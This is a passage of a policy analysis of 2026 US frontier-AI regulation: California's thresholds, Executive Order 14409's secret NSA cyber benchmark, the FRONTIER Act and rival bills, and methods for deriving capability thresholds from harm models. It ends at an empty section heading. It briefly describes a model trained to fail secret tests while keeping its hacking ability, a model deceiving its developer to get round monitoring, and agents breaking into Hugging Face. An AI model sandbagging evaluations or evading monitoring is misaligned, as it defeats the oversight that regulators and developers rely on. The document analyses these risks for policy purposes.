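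SB 53 does set numerical thresholds for harm. The statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This is far below OpenAI's figure for severe harm, so a model could stay below OpenAI's High level and still pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition. The law doesn't prevent this, because developers choose the capability thresholds in their own frameworks.

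New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same pattern. New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois adds independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* called the bill's main distinguishing feature. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* also counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on what should happen when a framework proves too weak.

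### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that a White House official said the framework was ready by its deadline.

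Once the process exists, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

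Suppose a developer asks for a determination on a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. The model passes the threshold, and the director labels it. The developer lends it to the government for 30 days and then to the hospitals' software suppliers, who start repairing the flaws. After that, the developer releases the model to the public on a date it chooses. If the government finds something alarming on day 20, it cannot use the order to delay the release, because one clause rules out using this part of the order to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. The order also sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply.

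An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying new releases. That makes developers more likely to take part, but it also means the review is not supposed to delay the model's release to the public, including attackers.

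The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identified three ways dangerous models might be missed: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The briefing also warned that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model would not receive the label for helping novices make a biological weapon.

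The order created no licensing power, but companies were still subject to government control. In the same month, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which makes the voluntary framework look less optional to any company deciding whether to join.

### The dispute over a secret threshold

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark classified. Hickok (2026), a critic of the classified benchmark, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also makes the test harder to game. A developer that knew the tasks could avoid the label by training its model to fail them while keeping the rest of its hacking ability. Models could also solve published tasks from memory, as Astra did with one task in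 ExploitBench.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a company can decline to hand over its model but "can't decline the label", and can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind it. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Hickok objects more broadly that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA treats companies consistently. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where published criteria and records let courts and independent experts review decisions later.

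Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 50, and a model solves 53. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 63%, so a different set of tasks might well have put it below the threshold. A developer that sees only the label cannot point this out. It also cannot tell whether the NSA allowed the model one attempt at each task or ten, which could easily matter more than the three tasks by which it passed the threshold.

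The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA helps to set the standard and its director then decides who has met it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The extra step would take time and resources, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

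Much of the dispute comes from treating the whole test as a single secret. The government could publish the broad kinds of attack it tests, the number of attempts and tools it allows, the score required and the margin of error, while classifying the tasks themselves, much as an exam board publishes the syllabus and pass mark but not the questions. Some secrecy would have to remain, because an adversary might learn from even a broad list something about what the government cannot test. How much secrecy is tolerable depends on how the result is used. Tests that few people have seen can support a label that triggers an invitation, but if an authority blocked a release on the same evidence, a judge would need to examine the tasks, as American courts already do with classified evidence in closed proceedings.

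### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with several colleagues. They had released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft came during an unusually busy few weeks of AI legislation, shortly after the Illinois bill and the executive order.

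Under the bill, a very large developer would have to retain a government-licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation. The auditor would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough and whether it follows its own framework. If the auditor found that a model had inadequate safeguards and posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the auditor would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

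The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

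An order could apply only to particular users or purposes, or only while a specified safeguard was missing. For example, if a model can attack networks but also helps defend them, the Secretary could block general access but let verified security teams keep using it. The Secretary would have to state the conditions for lifting the order and describe any correction that would remove the danger.

The test for issuing the order is vague. The bill uses California's harm figure and covers only harm from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the bill sets no minimum probability. It defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which, read literally, covers any catastrophic risk that exists today, even if the harm might be years away.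 A court might well read "imminent" more strictly, but the definition leaves a company and the Secretary much room to dispute whether a risk qualifies.

Auditors would apply a different standard, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage would pass, because the expected loss is $5 billion. But that 1% chance could still count as a foreseeable and material risk of more than $1 billion in damage, in which case the Secretary could act against a model that the auditor had rightly cleared.

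Under the bill, information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too. But the definition's separate reference to weapons assistance "that is not publicly available" doesn't exclude foundation models as a source, so a company's lawyers would probably still make that argument.

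An emergency order does not require a pre-deployment test. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the finding, officials must apply them and attach the results. If no such methods exist, the Secretary can proceed on other evidence. This gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods, because publishing them creates an obligation to use them. A duty to publish would remove that incentive.

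The rules on reporting give even less weight to conduct tests. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can trigger a report, but not if it does so in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. This exception keeps routine safety research from flooding the authorities with reports, but it also excludes some of the earliest evidence that a model might deceive its developer in real use. The forum analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the government would learn a great deal under this bill but could act only on large events. Loss of control of a model would be reportable even if it did no damage, while a suspension would require a catastrophic risk.

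### Rival bills and where they stand

Anthropic has been showing US lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an October 2026 Reuters story that relays a Politico report. The draft would let the government block a model only if it poses a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. No other department could suspend a model.

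The harm figures are almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act, so the main difference is who decides. A judge is less open to political pressure than a cabinet member and would expect evidence before acting. But going to court would be slower, and the model would remain in use while an authority made its case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also has an interest in a rule that stops other departments from suspending its models, given what happened to it in June. Both proposals would make their own procedure the only federal route for this kind of suspension, though the FRONTIER Act would do so only for action based on imminent catastrophic risk.

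Both would also displace some state law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. Anthropic argued in its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), the basis for its draft bill, that courts should read any such displacement narrowly and that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". If the federal emergency power proved hard to use, displacing state rules could leave the country with weaker oversight than it has now.

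The American AI Security Act comes closest to making release depend on a test. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reported that developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access to each model, and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

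Under this bill, a company's right to sell its product could depend on what an intelligence agency found, which would make the secrecy dispute a practical problem. An earlier, related U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

Other members of Congress have proposed intervening without a test. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to ban "superintelligence" outright. Their summary, as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations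 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), defined it partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance". This is a capability threshold, but without a list of tasks or a pass mark, an official could not tell which model had crossed it.

None of these federal proposals had become law by mid-November 2026. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House then left Washington until after the midterm elections. The American AI Security Act went to the same committee and to the Intelligence Committee. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and Gottheimer was already discussing what the next Congress might do.

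### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document that commits each company to four layers of control. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the companies' promise of internal controls over their models' "capabilities and alignment", covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking. A separate internal team will check those controls, an outside auditor will assess whether they work "as intended", and an independent committee of the board will oversee the rest. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards, and said it may "make sense to codify these steps" later.

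The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies sets no threshold, so an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without saying whether its model is safe to release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly welcomed the agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* but found a large gap. The companies' responsibilities are clear, yet they cannot know when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. Cato also suggests that the agreement might have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission polices misleading claims by businesses and might act against a company that publicly promised these controls and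 then failed to provide them. That would punish a broken promise, possibly long after the model's release.

### Mandatory review, voluntary review or outside verification

A voluntary system is weakest where danger is most likely. If nine out of ten developers submit their models and the tenth holds back because it expects a bad result, the review misses the model that most needed it. Mandatory review removes that choice, and a cautious company no longer has to fear that a rival will gain by skipping the test. Gottheimer adds that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would partly address his point about clearances, though they would serve as additional assessors within a government process.

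The main objection to mandatory review is delay. Under Gottheimer's timetable, a company that made six substantial modifications a year, each reviewed in turn, would spend 180 to 360 days of that year waiting. His bill limits the delay by allowing release if the government misses its deadline, but if the agency is understaffed, a company could wait until the deadline and still get no review. Without that provision, the same agency could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. The right default depends on the stakes, and automatic approval would be hard to defend for a model that had already shown signs of a Critical cyber ability. Reviews before release would also miss harm done earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

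Supporters of voluntary review can point out that the agencies finished the framework for the executive order in about two months, while the mandatory bills were still in committee in November. Companies may also share more with a government that cannot use what it learns to block them, and Trump said he rejected the longer review to protect the American lead over China. Critics can cite the gaps that the Congressional Research Service identified, and Hickok's worry that an administration with broad discretion can favor some companies over others. A company that refuses a government invitation has no assurance that it won't be penalized. Published criteria would reduce that worry without requiring licensing.

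The argument for letting developers set the rules, with outsiders checking compliance, is that developers understand their own models best and can revise a threshold in weeks, where a legislature might take years. Cato prefers auditors that companies choose and the government does not license, because it fears that licensing would make the system rigid. The objection is that an auditor who only checks compliance will pass a company that follows a weak rule. xAI removed its specific thresholds after releasing a model that exceeded them, so an auditor checking compliance with the revised document would not have found that breach. Companies that can choose their auditors may also prefer lenient ones.

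The FRONTIER Act answers this objection better than the Joint Commitment does. Its auditors would judge whether the rules are adequate, would need to show their independence from the industry, and could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The bill would partly address that concern by allowing companies to remove trade secrets from the published reports. It does less to help auditors decide whether a given test result makes a billion-dollar attack likely enough to matter. To decide that, they would need a model of how the ability would lead to the harm, as well as the harm figure in the statute.

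## Deriving a threshold from a model of harm

To judge whether a test result means a billion-dollar attack is likely, an auditor needs an account of how the tested ability would lead to the attack. An authority could use the same account to set the threshold. It would decide how much expected harm to accept, model the path from ability to harm, and solve for the level of ability at which expected harm reaches that limit. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over a period such as a year.

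*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using a limit on harm to help set capability thresholds, which developers would then mainly rely on. Industries with a limit on harm usually compare it directly with a risk estimate before a major decision. Unusually, US nuclear regulators also use their limit to help decide which safety measures to require. The paper concludes that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the direct basis for release decisions. It also argues that regulators have a better claim than companies to choose the limit, because the harm falls on the public.

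### How much harm to accept

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly choose a limit by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Copying gives no clear answer because, in one survey they cite, the accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Weighing benefits is also hard. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and measured the benefit by company revenue, but revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute to science.

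A limit on expected harm also treats very different dangers alike. Five attacks a year costing $100 million each have the same expected harm as a one-in-20 annual chance of a $10 billion disaster. The Dutch nuclear regulator handles this by requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. An AI authority could do something similar, but it would need a separate probability for each size of disaster, and the largest ones are the hardest to estimate.

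The authority must also decide how many dangers a single limit covers. If it allows $300 million of added harm for each of ten kinds of attack, it has accepted $3 billion in total.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Criminals attempt a certain kind of cyberattack 2,000 times a year. Without AI, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $100 million of harm. That makes two successes and $200 million of expected harm a year.

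The authority decides that a new model may add $300 million, which brings the total to $500 million, or five successes. Five successes in 2,000 attempts is a rate of 0.25%, so the line lies at an uplift of 2.5 times. A model that raises attackers' success rate by more than that crosses it. (Trials with people and expert estimates are the usual sources for the uplift figure.)

In general, the uplift at the threshold is 1 + A ÷ (s × B), where A is the added harm the authority allows, B is the expected harm without the model, and s is the share of attempts that get the model's help. The threshold changes whenever the circumstances do.

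| Circumstances | Harm without the model | Uplift at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 attempts, all with the model's help | $200 million | 2.5 times |
| 4,000 attempts, whether or not the model exists | $400 million | 1.75 times |
| 4,000 attempts, half of them by people the model attracts | $200 million | 1.25 times |
| 2,000 attempts, with safeguards that deny help to 80% | $200 million | 8.5 times |

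The third row needs a separate calculation because everything the newcomers do is attributable to the model. With 4,000 attempts, the $500 million total allows a success rate of only 0.125%. If the model attracted 3,000 newcomers, it would use up the whole allowance without making anyone more skilled. A test of uplift alone would not detect this, since it measures how well people do once they try, not how many try.

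Now take a model with an uplift of 4 times. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, so every attempt gets help and the model adds $600 million of harm, twice the allowance. Behind safeguards that stop 80% of attackers, the same model adds $120 million and passes. If someone then finds a jailbreak and the safeguards stop only 40%, the added harm rises to $360 million and the model fails, although its abilities have not changed. A single capability threshold would therefore be too loose for open weights or too strict for a service with strong safeguards. An authority would need a separate threshold for each form of release, and would have to apply a stricter one to a model when its safeguards weakened.

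The success rate is usually the product of the success rates of several steps. If attackers get into a network 50% of the time, then reach the important systems 10% of the time, and then disable the backups 2% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. A model that made entry certain would only double the overall rate. To reach the threshold of 2.5 times, the model would also have to improve a later step, for instance by raising the last rate from 2% to 2.5%.

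### Real figures for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried the calculation with numbers, aiming for minimum thresholds that every developer would share. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, and a cost of $4 million per successful attack, for a total of $100 billion a year.

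They then supposed that anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. For this kind of ransomware, they assumed 10% more attempts and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed, which adds $12 billion in harm. Across all ten kinds of attack, the estimated increase was $67.9 billion a year.

The 60% comes from the model's 6 successes in 10 runs of The Last Ones, the simulated network without defenders. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied estimates for each step of an attack, which gave 8.4% for what should be the same quantity, and they did not resolve the difference. Using 8.4% would cut the contribution of the two kinds of attack that depend on this rate from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. On the other hand, they lowered the estimate by applying the 60% only to the extra attempts, which assumes that existing criminals would gain nothing from the model. If the original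 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, this kind of ransomware would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

A more basic difficulty is that the calculation does not identify a capability level at which an authority should act. The estimate is still $49.9 billion for a model that never completes The Last Ones, because nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common crime that takes less skill. Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with a reference of $1 billion, and the estimate exceeds that reference many times over at every level of ability they considered.

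It says much more about the form of release.

| Form of release | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Safeguards would have to cut harmful exposure to about 1.5% of its unrestricted level to bring the yearly harm from public access below $1 billion. An audit could use 1.5% as a target, but the multipliers behind the table are the researchers' own guesses. The $1 billion figure comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, whereas the table adds up many small crimes over a year.

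Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access. Its estimated harm stays above $1 billion if they use the lowest estimate of cybercrime, or if they instead assume that AI helps defenders enough to cancel out the common crime. Combining both assumptions with the 8.4% success rate lowers the estimate to about $0.55 billion. An authority could reasonably use such a model to demand evidence about who can get access, but would struggle to defend a suspension with it.

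### A minimum that does not depend on the model

Anterola and colleagues justify their proposed cyber minimum differently. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed The Last Ones even once, with a budget of 100 million tokens and with the harness and number of runs fixed in advance. No model had done so before 2026, and they argue that a threshold set at the first success is harder to dispute than one set at a chosen success rate. They would add higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened targets.

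The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the chosen method, any success puts the lower end above zero. One success in 10 runs, for example, puts it at about 0.25%. A single run can therefore still decide the result, and more testing makes the rule stricter, because a model with a true success rate of 2% has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 runs and a 64% chance in 50.

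Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would solve this, but it would bring back the arbitrary number. Small discrepancies could also change the outcome. Anterola and colleagues record 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5, while the result cited earlier was 3 in 10. The lower end is 2.5% for the first result and 6.7% for the second, so GPT-5.5 would exceed the threshold only on the second.

A shared minimum would still have treated two similar releases alike. In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and applied safeguards. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for Mythos Preview but chose to be more restrictive than OpenAI, keeping the model from the public. A shared minimum would have made that caution mandatory.

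### Combining uncertain evidence

A single best guess for each input hides how uncertain the result is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. New evidence about any quantity changes the estimates for the others.

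Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get passwords or money. They cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of messages that an automated AI system had researched and written, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% of ordinary phishing messages. Suppose that AI writes 10% of all phishing messages, a share invented for illustration. The average click rate is then 0.1 × 54% + 0.9 × 12%, or 16.2%. If the share rises to 60%, the average rises to 37.2%. The same figures also give the chance that a message someone clicked on came from AI, which is one in three when AI writes 10% of messages. A full network would also include spam filters, the number of criminals and the losses per victim, each with a range of values.

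The method makes assumptions visible, so critics can dispute one arrow in the model or one probability instead of rejecting the whole estimate. It also shows which uncertain input matters most, and so what an authority should measure next. But it can't make up for missing data. For example, Jackson and colleagues report that observed phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the increase AI caused, because the period begins before capable chatbots were in wide use and the count does not separate AI-written messages from others.

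They do not fill in a complete network or propose a number for the threshold. Their sample threshold includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and they admit that it keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in developers' frameworks. They also acknowledge that nobody has a dataset of intolerable AI harms to check such a network against, and suggest testing whether it would have predicted later incidents.

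The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is. A regulator that challenged a developer's estimate would therefore be comparing one contested method with another.

### Missing inputs for biological weapons

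Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons and concluded that they could not derive a minimum. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks, however, have been so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of the whole process, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but no one can check their estimates against actual attacks.

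They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. Current tests mostly cover planning and parts of enhancement. Acquisition, preparation and delivery depend more on materials and hands-on skill. The main missing input is an estimate of how much a model helps at those stages. They found no test that covers the whole process, has been validated by outsiders and leaves room for better models to score higher.

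Acquisition and delivery can each happen by several routes, which raises the chance that an attacker succeeds. If an attacker has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. An analyst who considered only one route would understate that chance by almost half.

With these estimates, Anterola and colleagues would simulate the whole process many times. A model would cross the threshold if its uplift exceeded a level such as 2 times at the 90th percentile of the simulations, so a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous uplift would be enough. They would count only uplift concentrated in the three hard stages, because scores on planning tests are already near their ceiling. This restriction is debatable, since in their own formula a model that doubles the chance of success at any stage doubles the overall risk. The next model's help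 with planning matters less only if earlier models have already given attackers most of that help, which depends on the choice of baseline.

### A threshold for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in effect already accepted, and arrived at progress five times faster than trend for at least three months. They did not model the harm from such research because nothing comparable has happened.

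The test measures progress with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It divides the rise in a company's score between two models by the time between them, then compares the result with the company's earlier trend. For Anthropic, the scores read off the company's own version of the index were 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 161 for Mythos Preview. The models came out 134 days apart, so the rate was about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, well short of five times.

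The proposed rule tests only the rate of progress, so a company that progressed at four times the trend for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the threshold. The rule therefore differs from Anthropic's threshold, even though five times the trend for three months and twice the trend for a year both add one year of extra progress. Companies can also lower the measured acceleration by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released the same version of Mythos Preview two months later, the measured acceleration would have been about 1.8 times. Anterola and colleagues accept that outside audits might be needed to prevent this.

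Like the developers' own measures of pace, this measure can't show that AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause. That is a fair argument for closer monitoring, but an authority can't use it to estimate how much harm a fivefold rate would cause or to justify setting the threshold at fivefold rather than threefold.

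### The dispute over marginal risk

The worked example measured added harm relative to a world without AI models. An authority could instead use the models already available as the baseline, as most discussions of marginal risk do, and the choice of baseline can reverse its decision on whether to intervene.

Suppose the rule allows each release to add $300 million to the existing expected harm. The first release raises it from $200 million to $500 million, the second to $800 million and the fifth to $1.7 billion. Every developer has obeyed the rule, yet expected harm is more than eight times its original level. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Anterola and colleagues guard against the same problem in their research threshold by calculating the trend from a fixed set of years. If the trend were constantly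 recalculated, a steady acceleration might never count as a break from it.

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault. Suppose a downloadable model has already raised expected harm to $600 million, above the limit of $500 million, and a second model then gives attackers the same help. The authority would block the second model under the fixed baseline, but attackers would keep using the first, so the public would lose the second model's benefits without becoming any safer.

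The defence that a model adds no harm is weaker when several companies use it, because each can be right about its own model even though the models together add a lot of harm. If five interchangeable models are available, removing one does not reduce harm, because criminals switch to another, but removing all five might prevent $400 million of harm a year. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies also count models they expect competitors to release, each could act recklessly because it expects the others to.

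They recommend that a rule state its baseline explicitly, including whether it counts existing AI systems and, if so, whose. They also prefer absolute increases to percentages, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

An authority could use both baselines. The total since a fixed date would show whether the situation had become unacceptable, and the marginal figure would show whether restricting a particular model would help. If the total were too high but no single model added much, the authority could impose the same conditions on all hosted models or pay for better defences.

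### Missed dangers and needless delays

Any threshold will let some dangerous models through and stop some harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety where the harm would be severe or irreversible, which means accepting more needless delays. They also describe using two thresholds, as many industries do, to avoid relying too heavily on one. An activity above the upper threshold cannot go ahead. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. For AI, exceeding the upper threshold could justify blocking a release, while exceeding only the lower one could justify requiring better safeguards.

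The authority also has to decide when to test a model, because a test before release takes time and may be wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model would bring $400 million of benefits in its first year, but has a 30% chance of being dangerous and doing $1 billion of harm in that year. Releasing it immediately is worth $400 million minus $300 million of expected harm, or $100 million on average. Delaying release by three months for a perfect test costs a quarter of the benefits, leaving $300 million, but lets the authority release the model only if it is harmless. Testing first is therefore worth 0.7 × $300 million, or $210 million on average.

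A poor test removes most of the gain. If the test passes 40% of dangerous models and fails 20% of harmless ones, the average falls to $114 million, barely more than the average from releasing the model immediately. Testing a model before release is therefore worth most when the test is accurate and quick.

For a hosted model, the authority could also allow a small release first and learn from real use, because it can still withdraw access. It cannot withdraw open weights once they are released, so the same doubts justify a longer wait.

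Rare catastrophes can dominate these calculations. A scenario with a 1% yearly chance of $100 billion in damage adds $1 billion of expected harm, more than three times the allowance in the worked example. If the true chance is 0.01%, it adds only $10 million. No test of a model can distinguish between those two probabilities. An analyst who assigns a cautious 1% to each of ten such scenarios will find almost any capable model unacceptable, while one who omits every unprecedented scenario will make the opposite mistake. Companies have a reason to underestimate the risk, and Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate separate steps so that nobody can manipulate the total.

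*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. This separation could limit exaggeration, because people who have imagined a disaster vividly may believe in it too easily. The underwriters would still have no record of similar AI disasters on which to base their estimates.

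### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Medicines are the best-known example of a product that governments keep off the market until tests support its release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of system approval regulation. The state requires a minimum amount of experimentation and bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results.

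Unlike a simple safety check, the arrangement gives a company a strong reason to produce evidence, because it can't sell without it, and a company that expects its product to fail may never apply. The arrangement also biases drug agencies towards delay. An agency takes the blame for approving a harmful drug, because the victims are identifiable, but few people know which patients it harmed by delaying a useful one. An AI authority would probably lean the same way, even where its own calculation favoured release.

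The evidence is much less similar. A drug trial gives a defined product at a set dose to people with a particular condition, and measures both benefits and side effects in them. If a serious side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. A frontier model has no single use or dose. Its worst harms may fall on people who never used it, after a criminal has misused it, and no one can run a trial with thousands of real attackers. The tests measure some of the steps that lead to harm, and the authority has to estimate the remaining steps with a model of harm like those above.

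A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer can update an AI model, and users can give it new tools or combine it with other models. Carpenter and Ezell say the main obstacles to approval regulation for AI include the difficulty of defining the product, deep uncertainty about the harms, risks that can spread, and the number of different actors involved in building and using a system. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, whereas a regulator can usually have a dangerous drug withdrawn from sale.

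These differences weaken the case for a single, permanent approval of a model. They matter less for a narrower licence, which covers a specific version, set of users and set of safeguards, and which the authority reviews when any of these change. The authority could then check the parts of the harm calculation that the developer controls, such as who has access and how often the safeguards fail.

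## Controlled tests of what a model can do

A harm calculation also needs a figure for the model's ability, which comes mainly from capability tests. Cybersecurity is the best field for judging these tests because the only official US threshold that depends on a pre-deployment test is the NSA's cyber benchmark. That benchmark is secret, but UK AISI publishes its own cyber results in enough detail to show how far an authority could rely on such scores.

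### Results from three simulated networks

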